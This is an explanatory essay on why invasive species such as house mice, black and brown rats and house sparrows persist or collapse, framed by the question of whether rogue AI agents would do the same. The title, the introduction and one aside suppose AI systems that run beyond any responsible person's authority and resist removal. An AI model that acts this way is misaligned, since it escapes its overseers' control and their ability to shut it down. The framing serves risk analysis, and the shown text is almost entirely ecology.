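# Why some invasive species last for centuries, and whether rogue AI agents would

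## What it means for an invader to persist or collapse

An invasive species, or invader, is a species that people have moved outside its native range, where it breeds and spreads. Some invaders multiply quickly and then dwindle. The budgerigar, a small Australian parrot kept as a cage bird, did this in Florida, where a wild population grew and spread quite widely before declining for reasons nobody has established. Other invaders, such as house mice, some rats and house sparrows, have lived among people for centuries, and in some places for millennia.

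Three traits are obvious candidates to explain why some invasive species last: the ability to use many foods, habitats or methods (generalism), a close association with people, and rapid reproduction. Rogue AI agents are AI systems that act over many steps and keep running without the authority of any person responsible for them. If they ran on computers and networks that people built, which of these traits would they share, and would those traits make them hard to remove?

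### The stages of an invasion

Botanists and zoologists long described invasions in different terms. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged the two traditions into one sequence of four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. A species must overcome several barriers to complete the sequence. It has to cross a geographical barrier, escape captivity or cultivation (if people brought it in that way), survive, reproduce, disperse, and cope with the conditions in each new place it reaches. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, lists the same stages and barriers under *invasion stages*.

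Introduction happens when individuals enter the new environment by release, by escape or as stowaways. Establishment happens when the population sustains itself without further releases. During spread, the species moves into places less and less like the one where it started, so it in effect has to establish itself repeatedly.

The budgerigar has reached different stages of invasion in different places. In Britain, escaped birds do not survive long. On Tresco, one of the Isles of Scilly, a small free-flying population bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people gave it extra food and shelter, so it never became established. In Florida, the birds became established and spread, but then declined. This suggests that no one could have predicted the outcome from the species' traits without also knowing something about the place.

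A trait can also help at one stage and do nothing at the next. An attractive appearance makes people more likely to ship a parrot overseas as a pet, but it does not help the bird survive a winter. The zebra mussel disperses more readily than the related quagga mussel and so tends to reach new waters first, but the quagga mussel usually outcompetes it. Gene variants that favour dispersal and early growth may likewise become less useful once an invasion has matured.

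Blackburn and colleagues conclude from this that researchers who want to learn why some species pass a stage should compare them only with species that failed at that same stage. The rule extends to persistence, so house mice should be compared with invaders that also established and spread but then collapsed. Comparing them with species that never established would mostly show what helps a species establish.

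### Three quantities behind a population's fate

Propagule pressure is how many individuals people introduce, and how often. The growth rate, r, is how fast a population grows per individual when it is uncrowded. The carrying capacity, K, is the population size that the available resources can sustain.

Suppose ships land pregnant mice on an island with enough food for 1,000 mice, so K is 1,000. Each female would have a one in five chance of founding a line that survives the risky first years, independent of the other females. One female would fail 80 percent of the time. The chance that all would fail is about 11 percent with ten females (0.8 to the tenth power) and about 1 percent with twenty.

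Once the mice have taken hold, the simplest standard model of crowding, the logistic equation, gives their growth as

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K),

where N is the number of mice. With r at 0.5 per year, 10 mice take about nine years to become 500. With r at 1 they take about half as long. Either way the population levels off at 1,000. Now let the islanders seal their grain stores, so that K drops to 50. The population falls towards 50 at either growth rate, a loss of 95 percent.

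In this example, propagule pressure mostly affects whether the invasion starts, r affects how fast the island fills, and K sets how many mice remain. A high r also lets the mice rebuild their numbers after a poisoning campaign, if the food is still there.

The growth rate also has to stay above zero over the long run. Blackburn and colleagues point out that animals can survive and breed in a new place and still fail as a population, because bad years outweigh good ones. If good and bad years alternated, and the island's mice doubled in good years and fell to 40 percent of their number in bad ones, the population would shrink by 20 percent every two years and eventually die out.

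### Boom, bust and collapse

Biologists disagree about how often invaders boom and bust, partly because they have used the phrase to mean different things. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 56 papers and proposed definitions. In a solitary boom and bust, a population rises rapidly from zero or a low level to a high one, then drops and stays substantially lower, possibly at zero. In a recurrent boom and bust, the population rises and falls two or more times, perhaps with peaks that shrink over time.

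A biologist who watches a fluctuating population through only one rise and fall may mistake it for a solitary bust, so telling the two apart takes a long record. Of the 54 studies whose length Strayer and colleagues could establish, 22 covered ten years or less.

Strayer and colleagues chose not to set a numerical threshold for a bust. A fall that would be dramatic for trees, which live for decades, might be routine for plankton with several generations a year, and a manager worried about economic damage needs a different cut-off from a researcher comparing species. Past studies don't suggest a clear threshold either, because they have used "bust" for declines of very different sizes. Of the 29 quantitative studies that reported the size of a decline, nine reported falls of 50 to 74 percent and ten reported falls of more than 98 percent.

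Researchers often measure a bust by subtracting the lowest count after the peak from the peak itself. This method can also produce false busts, because noisy data will almost always have lower years after the highest one. When Strayer and colleagues tried it on simulated populations, it frequently showed busts in populations that had only grown and levelled off.

Comparing cases still requires a fixed definition of collapse. *Severe and rapid population declines in exotic birds* (Aagaard and Lockwood, 2016), a study of 68 introduced bird populations, provides a reasonable one: a fall of at least 90 percent within ten years that lasts at least three years. This definition is strict about depth but rather lenient about duration. Three years is very short compared with the time house mice have lived with people, and a population can recover from a very deep fall. *Precipitous Declines in Northern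 Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* (2020) gives the example of Australia's rabbits, which lost more than 90 percent of their density to the myxoma virus in the 1950s and again to a second virus that people introduced in 1995. They recovered each time as rabbits and virus evolved in response to each other. The reindeer of St Matthew Island, by contrast, crashed once and never recovered.

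Strayer and colleagues describe six causes of busts that are typical of invasions:

- Enemies accumulate: an invader often arrives without its usual predators, parasites and diseases, and loses that advantage as old enemies catch up with it or local ones learn to exploit it.
- Later invaders displace earlier ones, as quagga mussels do to zebra mussels.
- The effects of crowding arrive late, so the population overshoots what its resources can support and then oscillates or even dies out.
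- The invader spoils its own habitat, as smooth cordgrass did in the Yangtze estuary, where it grew for five years and then declined as the sediment it trapped cut down tidal flooding.
- A population with few founders has little genetic variety, which can leave it exposed to inbreeding, a new disease or extreme weather.
- People suppress the invader by hunting, poisoning or harvesting it, or by releasing its natural enemies.

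None of these guarantees a bust. In the Hudson River, the yearly death rate of zebra mussels rose from 46 percent to over 99 percent during the first twenty years of the invasion, partly because native blue crabs ate more of them. The population did not fall, because enough young mussels settled each year to replace the dead.

Of the 56 papers, 35 hypothesized a cause of collapse and only 16 demonstrated one. Human control was the best-documented cause, but a collapse that people caused doesn't show that the invader would have declined on its own. Strayer and colleagues are therefore wary of the popular advice to leave invaders alone until they subside.

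Some busts may have little to do with being foreign. *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* (Oro and Tirabassi, 2026) analysed forty years of counts of 47 waterbird species returning to 53 Spanish wetlands after restoration. These were mostly native birds moving back into their old range, yet boom and bust appeared in over 75 percent of the cases analysed, and only about 20 percent of colonizations led to long-term persistence. The 75 percent figure needs some care because the basic test required only that average numbers rise to a peak and then drop. Even the stricter version required a fall to below half the peak, far less than a 90 percent decline. Still, the result makes it harder to treat busts as peculiar to alien species, and it suggests that colonizations usually fail to last.

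### What exactly persists

Persistence means continued presence after establishment. A claim about persistence is vague unless it specifies the place, the period and what is present. An invader can collapse and still persist, as rabbits in Australia have after two enormous declines. At least four things can persist.

The smallest unit that can persist or collapse is a local population, such as the budgerigars of Tresco. Local populations come and go easily, and a species can persist in a region while many of them fail. Lionfish in the northern Gulf of Mexico declined steeply after a skin disease appeared, but *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* treats a permanent crash as unlikely because lionfish from elsewhere can restock the area.

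A genetic lineage can disappear while the species stays. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) recount in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that the domestic pigs of western Eurasia first descended from Near Eastern wild boar, but interbred so heavily with European wild boar that they lost virtually all of their Near Eastern ancestry. Pigs remained in Europe throughout this change.

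Finally, a role can persist while different species fill it. When quagga mussels replaced zebra mussels across much of the Great Lakes, the total number of mussels rose vastly, and so did their effects on the rest of the ecosystem. Anyone counting only zebra mussels would have seen a collapse and might have thought the trouble was passing. Similarly, if every copy of one AI model were deleted, another model could fill its role.

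The harm an invader does can also change independently of its numbers, so it can persist at full strength by one measure and collapse by the other. In the Hudson, the mussels' effect on zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in the water, boomed and then faded between 1993 and 2013. The effect had almost no correlation with the number of mussels, apparently because their body sizes changed.

### Commensal, domesticated and feral

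House mice, house sparrows and the rats of towns and farms are commensals, a term ecologists traditionally use for species that benefit from another species without affecting it. Rats don't fit this definition well, since they eat stored grain and carry disease. *An Ecological and Evolutionary Framework for Commensalism in Anthropogenic Environments* (Hulme-Beaman, Dobney and colleagues, 2016) therefore emphasizes dependence rather than harmlessness. Black rats in northern Europe depend on buildings because they survive there only by living indoors, whereas kestrels that roost on buildings don't need them. The label applies to populations rather than whole species, because a species can have commensal populations in some places and independent ones in others.

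Fawthrop, Cerca and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding human-commensalism through an ecological and evolutionary framework*, go further and require that a commensal population differ genetically from its non-commensal ancestors. A simpler definition works better for questions about persistence: a commensal is a wild animal that lives on food or shelter that people provide unintentionally. This definition leaves open how much the animal depends on people, which should be measured case by case.

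The definition of domestication is more contested. Lord and colleagues call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside a human-made environment, which makes house sparrows domestic animals. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that this definition would include bed bugs but exclude racehorses and broiler chickens. Kohl follows Darwin more closely and considers a population to be under domestication if it provides something to people and evolves to provide more of it. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* uses a broader definition and classes mice and rats as "commensal domesticates".

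Kohl's narrower sense is more useful for explaining persistence because it separates animals that people want from animals that people fail to keep out. Cattle have lived with people for some ten thousand years, but people have fed and bred them throughout, so their survival doesn't show how an animal lasts among people who don't want it.

*Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) uses "feral" for free-living organisms that descend mainly from domesticated ones. A house mouse in a barn is commensal because it lives off people, but it isn't feral because its ancestors were wild. Street pigeons are both feral and commensal, since they descend from domestic birds and live largely on food that people drop. When Covid-19 restrictions emptied Singapore's open-air food centres, pigeon numbers there fell by more than half, probably because the scraps had gone.

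## How long house mice, rats and house sparrows have lasted

House mice were living off people about 15,000 years ago, before anyone farmed. Black rats have done so for about 4,000 years. House sparrows seem to have started living off people as farming spread. Brown rats started doing so somewhere in East Asia, but archaeologists have not settled when.

All of these records have gaps. Archaeologists have teeth and bones from scattered sites, and geneticists use DNA to fill some of the gaps. A statement that mice have lasted 10,000 years in a region usually means that their remains turn up there repeatedly, with long periods between finds when there is no evidence of whether mice were present.

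### House mice

House mice have three main subspecies. According to *Genetic structure and demographic history of house mice in western Europe* (2025), they diverged from a population in and around the north of the Indian subcontinent roughly 200,000 to 500,000 years ago. The western subspecies, *Mus musculus domesticus*, lived wild in Iran long before people built villages there. *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal* (Cucchi, Papayianni and colleagues, 2020) reports its teeth from two caves in the Zagros mountains, where birds of prey had probably dropped them.

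In *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers* (2017), Lior Weissbrod, Fiona Marshall, Thomas Cucchi and colleagues traced how house mice came to live with people. They examined 272 molars from 14 sites in Israel, which Archaeology Magazine's *Mice May Have Lived With Humans Long Before Farming* (2017) dates to between 200,000 and 10,000 years ago. House mouse teeth look almost the same as those of a wild relative, the short-tailed Macedonian mouse, so Cucchi took high-resolution images of the teeth, measured their outlines and sorted them by small differences in shape.

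The key site was Ain Mallaha, a Natufian village in the Jordan Valley. The Natufians were hunter-gatherers who had begun to stay in one place for long periods. House mice appeared in the village more than 3,000 years before the earliest evidence of settled farming. *Mouse in the house tells tale of human settlement*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how house mice pushed most of the wild mice out of the settlement when people stayed put. When drought or food shortages made people move more often, wild mice became more common there again.

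Weissbrod and Marshall had seen a similar pattern in southern Kenya, where semi-nomadic Maasai herders share their settlements with two species of spiny mouse. The mix of those two species resembled the mix of house mice and wild mice at Ain Mallaha in the periods when its people moved more often. Spiny mice are different animals, so this only shows that the explanation is plausible. Still, the house mice of Ain Mallaha presumably bred at much the same rate throughout, and the main change was in how long people kept food and shelter in one place.

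Cucchi and colleagues later studied a much larger sample of 829 mouse specimens from 43 sites, between 40,000 and 3,000 years old. They found house mice in only the largest and longest-lived Natufian settlements, while smaller, briefer ones had only the native wild mouse. Large-scale grain storage began about two thousand years after the first house mice at Ain Mallaha, so they conclude that settled life started the relationship between mice and people and that farming then extended it. They found house mice in every early farming village they sampled in the Levant, Anatolia, the Zagros and Cyprus.

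The house mouse seems to have reached the Levant by itself after the coldest part of the last ice age, so it was not strictly an invader there. It became one about 10,800 years ago, when it stowed away on boats to Cyprus. The evidence for that date is a single molar from the floor of a communal building at the site of Klimonas. Archaeologists also found 41 other mouse remains there, along with gnawed pig bones, but Cyprus has a native mouse that could account for some of these. Evidence from later sites is clearer, and shows large numbers of house mice on Cyprus over the next few thousand years, up to about 8,000 years ago.

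Farmers then carried crops and livestock into Greece, but apparently not house mice. Ten samples from Neolithic sites on the Greek mainland were all wild Macedonian mice. Cucchi and colleagues suggest that house mice did not settle there because most villages were small and had no communal grain stores, native mice already occupied the houses, and too few house mice arrived from the Near East to keep a population going. In the terms of the previous section, carrying capacity and propagule pressure were both too low.

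The eastern subspecies, *M. m. musculus*, reached Romania and Serbia first, about 6,500 years ago. The western subspecies reached the Aegean about 4,000 years ago, when Bronze Age cities were trading heavily by sea. Archaeologists found a house mouse jaw in the cargo of the Uluburun ship, which sank off southern Turkey in the Late Bronze Age. House mice colonized the western Mediterranean during the first millennium BC and spread to Africa, Australia and the Americas in the last few centuries, presumably on colonists' ships.

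Most of these identifications rest on the shape of teeth. Only 85 of the 829 specimens were complete enough for Cucchi and colleagues to attempt DNA analysis and radiocarbon dating on the same animal, and they obtained 17 dates and 15 usable DNA sequences. The evidence also has large geographical gaps. Ancient Egypt grew a great deal of grain, which should have suited house mice well, yet *Environmental implications of Ptolemaic Period rodents and shrews* notes surprisingly little clear evidence of them there. Some of what exists is indirect, such as reports of rodent tunnels at a town of about 1700 BC. The lack of evidence probably has more to do with excavation than with a scarcity of mice.

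House mouse subspecies have also interbred. Renaud, Clarkson and colleagues (2026), in *Bioarchaeological evidence for hybridization between house mouse subspecies in early Neolithic Iran*, describe this happening near the time when mice began living alongside farmers. A long record of house mice in one place may therefore include more than one lineage.

### Black rats

Black rats came from South Asia, though their natural range may have extended further west. The earliest large finds of apparently commensal black rats come from settlements in the Indus Valley and Mesopotamia around 2000 BC. The rats reached the western Mediterranean late in the first millennium BC and moved north with the Romans. Their bones turn up throughout the Roman Empire from the 1st to the 5th century AD, but rarely beyond its northern frontier.

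After that, black rats become scarce in northern and western Europe. They reappear in the 9th and 10th centuries at trading towns such as Hedeby in Germany and Birka in Sweden, well outside their Roman range. Archaeologists could not tell from bones alone whether these rats were new arrivals or descendants of a Roman population that had survived undetected.

In 2022 a team that included David Orton, an archaeologist at the University of York, used ancient DNA to find out. The team assembled a reference genome from a wild black rat caught in California, then sampled 191 ancient rats from 33 archaeological sites. It recovered 67 mitochondrial genomes, the small sets of DNA that animals inherit only from their mothers, and 36 nuclear genomes, which hold the rest of an animal's DNA. The rats that yielded genomes lived between the 1st and 17th centuries.

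The mitochondrial DNA was most useful for tracing the rats' route into Europe. European rats shared lineages with rats from Iran and the Persian Gulf, but not with those from southern India to Madagascar, which suggests that they came overland through Southwest Asia.

The nuclear DNA of rats from temperate Europe fell into two clusters, one from the Roman and early Byzantine period and one from medieval times onward. The earliest rats in the medieval cluster came from Sulzbach in Bavaria and lived between the 8th and early 10th centuries. So one population largely replaced another at some point between the 6th and 10th centuries. The Past's *Ratting out* calls the medieval rats "virtually a new population".

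The replacement was incomplete. The team estimated that about 8 percent of the medieval rats' ancestry came from the Roman-era rats of western Europe. Some of those rats must have survived, most likely in a part of France or Iberia that the team had not sampled. The newcomers probably came from southern Europe, where black rats had survived, notably in Italy. If so, both waves go back to the same source.

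The team considered three possible causes for the gap:

- The western Roman economy broke down from the 5th century. Towns shrank, and the bulk grain shipments that had fed and transported rats stopped.
- The Justinianic Plague began in 541 and may have killed rats that had never met the plague bacterium before.
- The climate cooled from the middle of the 6th century.

The genomes are too few and too scattered in time to separate these causes. The University of York reports that the researchers consider the economic breakdown a likely cause, with climate and plague as possible contributors. Other evidence also points to the economy. The decline seems to begin in the 5th century, before the plague or the cooling, and black rats stayed common in the Balkans and Anatolia until at least the 6th century, while the eastern empire held together. Grain weevils followed a similar pattern in the former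 northern provinces, where they arrived with the Romans, apparently died out and returned in the Middle Ages. Weevils don't catch plague, but cold could have hurt them as well as rats.

Black rats declined after the Black Death of the 14th century, according to The Past, but they seem to have remained in Europe throughout. By then they had dense towns and busy grain routes to live on. The comparison with Roman rats is only suggestive, since medieval rats may have been more resistant to plague.

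Some of the gap could also be due to archaeologists having studied few sites from the 5th to 8th centuries in many regions. But they rarely find black rats even where they report other small mammals from this period, and the DNA independently supports a real decline. Neither kind of evidence can show whether the rats collapsed within ten years or declined slowly over a century.

The medieval population lasted much longer than the Roman one, from about the 9th century to the 18th, though its ancestry changed over that time, at least locally. Two rats from Buda Castle in Hungary, dating from the 17th century or later, got only about 18 percent of their ancestry from the medieval rats of central Europe. Their other ancestors may have arrived with the Ottomans, who occupied Buda from 1541.

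### How brown rats displaced black rats

The early history of the brown rat is unclear. Drexel University's *The Evolutionary History of Rats Has More Holes Than Swiss Cheese* reports that brown rats began living with people in Neolithic East Asia, whereas The Past says only that they had adapted to human settlements in Asia at least 850 years ago. A January 2026 preprint listed by the University of York supports the older date with evidence that brown rats lived alongside people in early Neolithic China. *The evolutionary history of wild and domestic brown rats (Rattus norvegicus)* (Munshi-South, Garcia and Orton, 2024) identifies finding and accurately dating old specimens as a key problem for the field.

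Brown rats reached Europe in the early 18th century, and by the end of that century naturalists in many countries were blaming them for a marked decline in black rats. Bones provide more detailed evidence from North America. *The ratting of North America* (Guiry, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) examines remains from 32 sites along the continent's Atlantic and Gulf coasts, including seven shipwrecks, dating from the 1550s to the early 1900s.

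Rat bones are easy to misidentify by shape, so Guiry and colleagues used collagen, a bone protein whose fragments differ slightly in mass between species. They tested 311 samples and identified 88 black rats and 172 brown rats. Earlier researchers had identified 46 of the bones by eye, and the collagen showed that six of those identifications were wrong.

Early brown rat remains in the Americas are hard to date. Radiocarbon works poorly for the period between the mid-1600s and 1950, and brown rats burrow, so a rat that died in 1800 can end up in a layer from 1700. Shipwrecks avoid both problems because historians know when the ships sank and no rats burrowed into them afterwards. The rats from six wrecks between 1559 and 1718 were all black rats. The seventh ship, the French privateer *Le Machault*, had a brown rat aboard when it sank in what is now New Brunswick in July 1760. This is the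 earliest brown rat in the Americas that molecular evidence confirms, though many reference works put the species' arrival at 1775.

Bones from land sites suggest that brown rats arrived earlier still. One bone from New Orleans was found in a layer dated to 1720–1740, and two from Virginia were in layers dated to 1735–1758. A statistical estimate based on the confirmed finds puts the arrival at about 1731, though that could be too early if a few of the rats had burrowed into older layers.

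Brown rats replaced black rats within a few decades. Black rats had been nearly the only rats in the region for some 200 years, but just two of the 108 specimens from after 1800 were black. About half of those 108 probably came from St Anne's Market in Montréal, where deposits spanning much of the 1800s contained 54 identified rats, all brown. Without them, black rats would make up about 4 percent of the later specimens instead of 2.

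Black rats' share much more likely fell because their numbers declined than because brown rats alone multiplied. If black rats had held steady, brown rats would have had to become some 25 to 50 times as numerous as them to reduce their share to between 2 and 4 percent. Guiry told Scientific American's *How Rats Took Over North America* that when brown rats arrive, "it's just like a ghost town for black rats". Observers at the time also remarked that black rats had disappeared from American coastal towns by the 1830s.

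Competition with brown rats for food is an imperfect explanation for why black rats became scarce. Guiry and colleagues measured nitrogen isotopes in the bones to estimate what the rats had eaten. The heavier isotope, nitrogen-15, builds up along the food chain, so animals that eat more meat or fish have more of it. Excluding fishing and whaling stations, brown rats averaged 1.8 parts per thousand more than black rats, which suggests that they ate more animal protein. The diets overlapped, but brown rats apparently made little use of some foods that black rats had eaten.

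Most of the brown rats lived later than most of the black rats, so a general rise in nitrogen-15 in town food could produce the same difference. Guiry and colleagues think this is unlikely across so many places and periods. Brown rats also had higher average nitrogen-15 at four of the five sites with both species, although the samples from each site are too small for a statistical test.

Brown rats took the richer food, which may have been what black rats most needed to breed well. They may also have driven black rats from nesting places or killed them. None of these explanations has much direct evidence yet. Climate probably mattered less, because the same replacement happened from Newfoundland to New Orleans.

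Brown rats have lost ground to other rats in some places. In New Zealand they arrived before black rats and were once abundant, but they disappeared from nearly all mainland forests in the late 19th century as black rats spread. *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* attributes this to the black rat's better climbing and its use of food in trees, though stoats, which kill brown rats, arrived at about the same time. In northern China, the Asian house rat has recently crossed the Yellow River and partly replaced a local subspecies of brown rat. *Asian house rats may facilitate their invasive success through suppressing brown rats* mentions a warming climate and greater resistance to rat poison as likely reasons. It is therefore hard to treat the brown rat as simply better at living alongside people, since each species does better in some surroundings than in others.

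### House sparrows

Evidence about the house sparrow's early history comes mainly from the DNA of living birds. The key comparison is with the Bactrianus sparrow, a Central Asian subspecies that has apparently kept the ancestral way of life. *Beak and skull shapes of human commensal and non-commensal house sparrows* describes it as a migratory bird of natural grassland and wetland that eats wild grass seeds and does not associate with settlements.

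In 2018 a team analysed the genomes of 120 birds from three Eurasian sparrow species, including three populations of Bactrianus sparrows, and fitted models of population history to the genetic differences. In the best-supported model, house sparrows and Bactrianus sparrows split about 11,000 years ago, and house sparrows expanded about 6,000 years ago, which is consistent with the birds following farmers into Europe.

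Both dates depend on assumptions about how fast sparrow DNA changes. Sparrows may also have moved in with people after the split, since two populations can separate for other reasons. It is also unclear whether the habit began only once. A project funded by the Research Council of Norway set out to test whether house sparrows became commensal several times, near different early farming societies.

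The 2018 team also looked for stretches of DNA where natural selection seemed to have acted recently in house sparrows but not in Bactrianus sparrows. The strongest signal came from a region that includes the genes COL11A and AMY2A. COL11A helps regulate the development of the face and skull. AMY2A belongs to a family of genes for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch, and researchers have linked that family to starchy diets in people and dogs. A bird that switched from wild seeds to cultivated grain would plausibly need a different beak and better starch digestion. But because the genes lie in the same region, selection on either one could have produced the signal.

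Skulls provide separate support for the change in shape. *Beak and skull shapes of human commensal and non-commensal house sparrows* compared 101 birds from five subspecies in Iran. The commensal subspecies shared subtle but consistent skeletal features that distinguished them from the non-commensal Bactrianus sparrows, and body size did not explain the difference. Farming had made cereal grains larger and changed their structure, so the skulls may have changed in response.

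The sparrow's spread overseas is far better documented. *The house sparrow in the service of basic and applied biology* (2020) places the first successful deliberate introduction in New York City in 1851 and counts over 250 recorded introductions or relocations worldwide. Acclimatization societies, which released familiar European animals in the colonies, were responsible for many of them. Others were failed attempts at pest control, and more recently sparrows have travelled by ship. Audubon's *How the House Sparrow Conquered the World Is Encoded in Its Genes* dates their arrival in Australia and New Zealand to the 1860s, in South America to the late 1800s and in Kenya to around 1950. They now live on every continent except Antarctica.

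The sparrow's success overseas is weaker evidence about its traits than it might seem, because people released so many of them (very high propagule pressure) and, after 1851, the birds arrived in places that already had farms and towns. Outside its native range, the sparrow has lasted at most about 175 years, far less time than the house mouse has lasted on Cyprus.

House sparrows have declined significantly in their native range since the 1970s, and populations elsewhere have shrunk too. The 2020 review describes the subject as contentious and lists infectious disease, pollution, pesticides and changes in predators among the suspected causes. New building methods and more efficient harvesting and storage of grain are also suspected. These could reduce nest sites and food, because sparrows commonly nest in roofs, eaves and walls and eat grain that people spill. If these changes are to blame,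 people have lowered the carrying capacity for sparrows without trying to control them. The species is still widespread, so it has persisted so far despite the decline in numbers.

### Which units lasted

For each animal, the answer depends on whether one follows a local population, a lineage, the species or the role.

| Animal | Local populations | Lineage | Species | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
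| House mouse | Gained and lost ground at Ain Mallaha as people settled or moved | Two subspecies reached Europe separately; some interbreeding in Iran | Commensal for about 15,000 years | Wild mice held it in small or short-lived settlements |
| Black rat | Vanished or nearly vanished from much of northern Europe after Rome, and again after 1700 | Roman-era rats contributed about 8 percent of medieval ancestry | Survived in southern Europe and returned north | Passed largely to brown rats in the 18th century |
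| Brown rat | Disappeared from most mainland forests in New Zealand | Poorly known before the 18th century | Roughly 300 years in Europe and somewhat less in North America | Taken from black rats; partly lost to Asian house rats in northern China |
| House sparrow | Some died out where people were absent | Split from Bactrianus sparrows about 11,000 years ago | Widespread, with declines since the 1970s | Tree sparrows fill it across eastern Asia |

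Species have the longest records here and local populations the shortest. The role of town rat is harder to trace during the black rat's absence. No other rat took it over, since brown rats would not reach Europe for another thousand years or so. If plague killed the Roman rats, northern Europe still had food and shelter for rats, and the role stayed open until new ones arrived. If the rats died out because towns and grain shipments were lost, the role itself had shrunk and grew back only with the medieval economy. In that case, the second wave of black rats succeeded because people had rebuilt the towns and grain trade that the first wave had lived on.

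## Generalism in diet, habitat and behaviour

House mice, rats and house sparrows eat a wide range of foods, and biologists often call them generalists. The word covers at least five traits, and an animal can have some of them without the others:

- Diet breadth is how many foods an animal can live on.
- Habitat breadth is how many kinds of place it can live in, such as forest, marsh and farmland.
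- Climate tolerance is the range of temperature and moisture it can survive.
- Behavioural flexibility is how readily it changes what it does, for example by trying a strange food or learning to avoid a new predator.
- Variation among individuals is how much members of a species differ from each other. A species may use many foods because every animal eats all of them, or because different animals eat different ones.

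Black rats in northern Europe have a broad diet but survive there only indoors, so a single score for generalism would be misleading.

### Measuring breadth

In 1968 the ecologist Richard Levins proposed a simple index of breadth. Krebs (2021), in *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, gives it as

B = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where each p is the share of the diet that comes from one food.

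An animal that eats four foods equally gets a quarter of its diet from each. The squares of these shares add up to 0.25, so B is 4. If another animal gets 90 percent of its diet from one food and the rest equally from the other three, the squares add up to about 0.813, so B is about 1.23. By this measure, its diet is hardly broader than that of an animal that eats only one food.

Real diets can produce the same effect. Krebs gives figures for two desert lizards of the southwestern United States, with their food sorted into 19 categories. Whiptail lizards ate food from all 19, but termites made up 30 percent of their diet, and their B is 5.8. Side-blotched lizards ate from every category except scorpions, but they spread their diet more evenly, and their B is 7.3.

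The index depends heavily on how researchers sort the foods. If a rat lives on kitchen waste, its B is 1 when the waste counts as one food, but 4 when the same waste is sorted into equal parts of bread, rice, meat and fruit. Habitats have the same problem, since a kitchen, a barn and a ship's hold could count as three habitats or as one. Krebs offers no simple fix and advises researchers to learn the animal's natural history first.

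The index also measures only what animals eat, which may be a much narrower range of foods than they could eat. A mouse in a granary may eat almost nothing but wheat and still be able to live on insects and weed seeds. A later version of the index partly corrects for this by comparing each food's share of the diet with its share of the food available. If wheat makes up 90 percent of both, and the other foods match too, the mouse gets the highest possible score. Neither version shows what the mouse would do if the wheat ran out, which matters most for persistence.

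### How breadth could prevent extinction

Suppose an animal population depends on one food that has a 10 percent chance of failing completely each year, and the population dies out if the food fails. Its chance of lasting 50 years is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.5 percent. If the animals can live on any one of four such foods, and each fails independently of the others, the chance of all four failing in the same year is only 1 in 10,000. The population's chance of lasting 50 years then rises to about 99.5 percent.

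Real animals probably gain much less than this. They have to switch foods in time, which takes some behavioural flexibility, and the foods that remain have to support enough animals for the population to survive. An animal that can eat many foods may also be worse at using each of them than a specialist.

The calculation also assumes that the foods fail independently. Suppose instead that all four come from the same town, and that each year there is a 2 percent chance that people abandon it. The chance of lasting 50 years then drops to about 36 percent, and adding more foods from the same town would barely raise it. Black rats may have faced this problem in northern Europe when the Roman economy broke down, since they would have lost many foods and warm buildings at once.

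Variation among individuals protects a population in a different way. If a quarter of the animals eat only wheat, a quarter only barley, and so on for four foods, B for the whole population is still 4. When the wheat fails, the wheat-eaters starve, but the other three quarters are unaffected and can rebuild the population. If every animal ate all four foods, each would lose a quarter of its food, and perhaps none would starve.

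### Evidence from introduced birds and mammals

Researchers have mostly tested generalism by asking which introduced species became established. A 2009 meta-analysis of introduced birds compared traits linked to population growth, traits that help a species cope with new surroundings, and traits that expose it to Allee effects, in which individuals do worse when few others are around. Habitat breadth had the strongest average effect of any trait. Birds prone to Allee effects tended to do worse.

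Diet breadth has been studied less, but Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues found in *Influences on the transport and establishment of exotic bird species* that parrots with broad diets were more likely to become established.

Behavioural flexibility is hard to measure across many species, so biologists often use brain size relative to body size as a stand-in. A study of birds introduced to New Zealand supported the idea that flexible species make better invaders. *Behavioural flexibility and invasion success in birds* (Sol, Timmermans and Lefebvre, 2002) then examined 69 species introduced to different parts of the world. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) reports that, among birds globally, species with larger brains that more often invent new behaviours are more likely to succeed.

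Sol and colleagues then tested mammals, using more than 440 introductions of 66 species. About 77 percent of the introductions succeeded. Species with large brains for their body size succeeded more often, even after the team accounted for the number of animals released, the region and how closely the species were related. The estimated effect on the log odds of success was 1.94, with a standard error of 0.64.

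The evidence for habitat breadth was weaker. Sol and colleagues counted how many of nine habitat types each species used. Each extra type raised the log odds by 0.29, which multiplies the odds of establishing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.3. But the standard error was 0.16, so the data are also consistent with no effect. Mammals that already used farmland, gardens or towns in their native range seemed to do somewhat better, but that result was uncertain too.

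González-Suárez, Bacher and Jeschke (2015) used much the same records to study variation within species in *Intraspecific Trait Variation Is Correlated with Establishment Success of Alien Mammals*. They covered 511 introductions of 97 species, and 76 percent of the introductions succeeded. They measured variation as a trait's standard deviation divided by its average, and fitted their final model to the 441 introductions with complete data. The table gives the effect of raising each factor by one standard deviation.

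| Factor | Effect on log odds (standard error) | Odds of establishing multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Number of animals released | 0.8 (0.18) | 2.2 |
| Variation in adult body mass | 0.6 (0.19) | 1.8 |
| Size of native range | 0.5 (0.15) | 1.6 |
| Variation in newborn body mass | −0.8 (0.21) | 0.45 |

Two species show how large the effect is. Adult arctic hares vary little in mass, and the model predicts that 33 percent of introductions of ten hares would succeed. Adult sika deer vary a lot in mass, and the model predicts that 88 percent of introductions of ten deer would succeed. Of the actual introductions, five of 11 succeeded for hares and nine of 11 for deer.

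Variation is not helpful in itself. Variation in newborns had the opposite effect, perhaps because it is a sign that mothers cannot shield their young from bad conditions.

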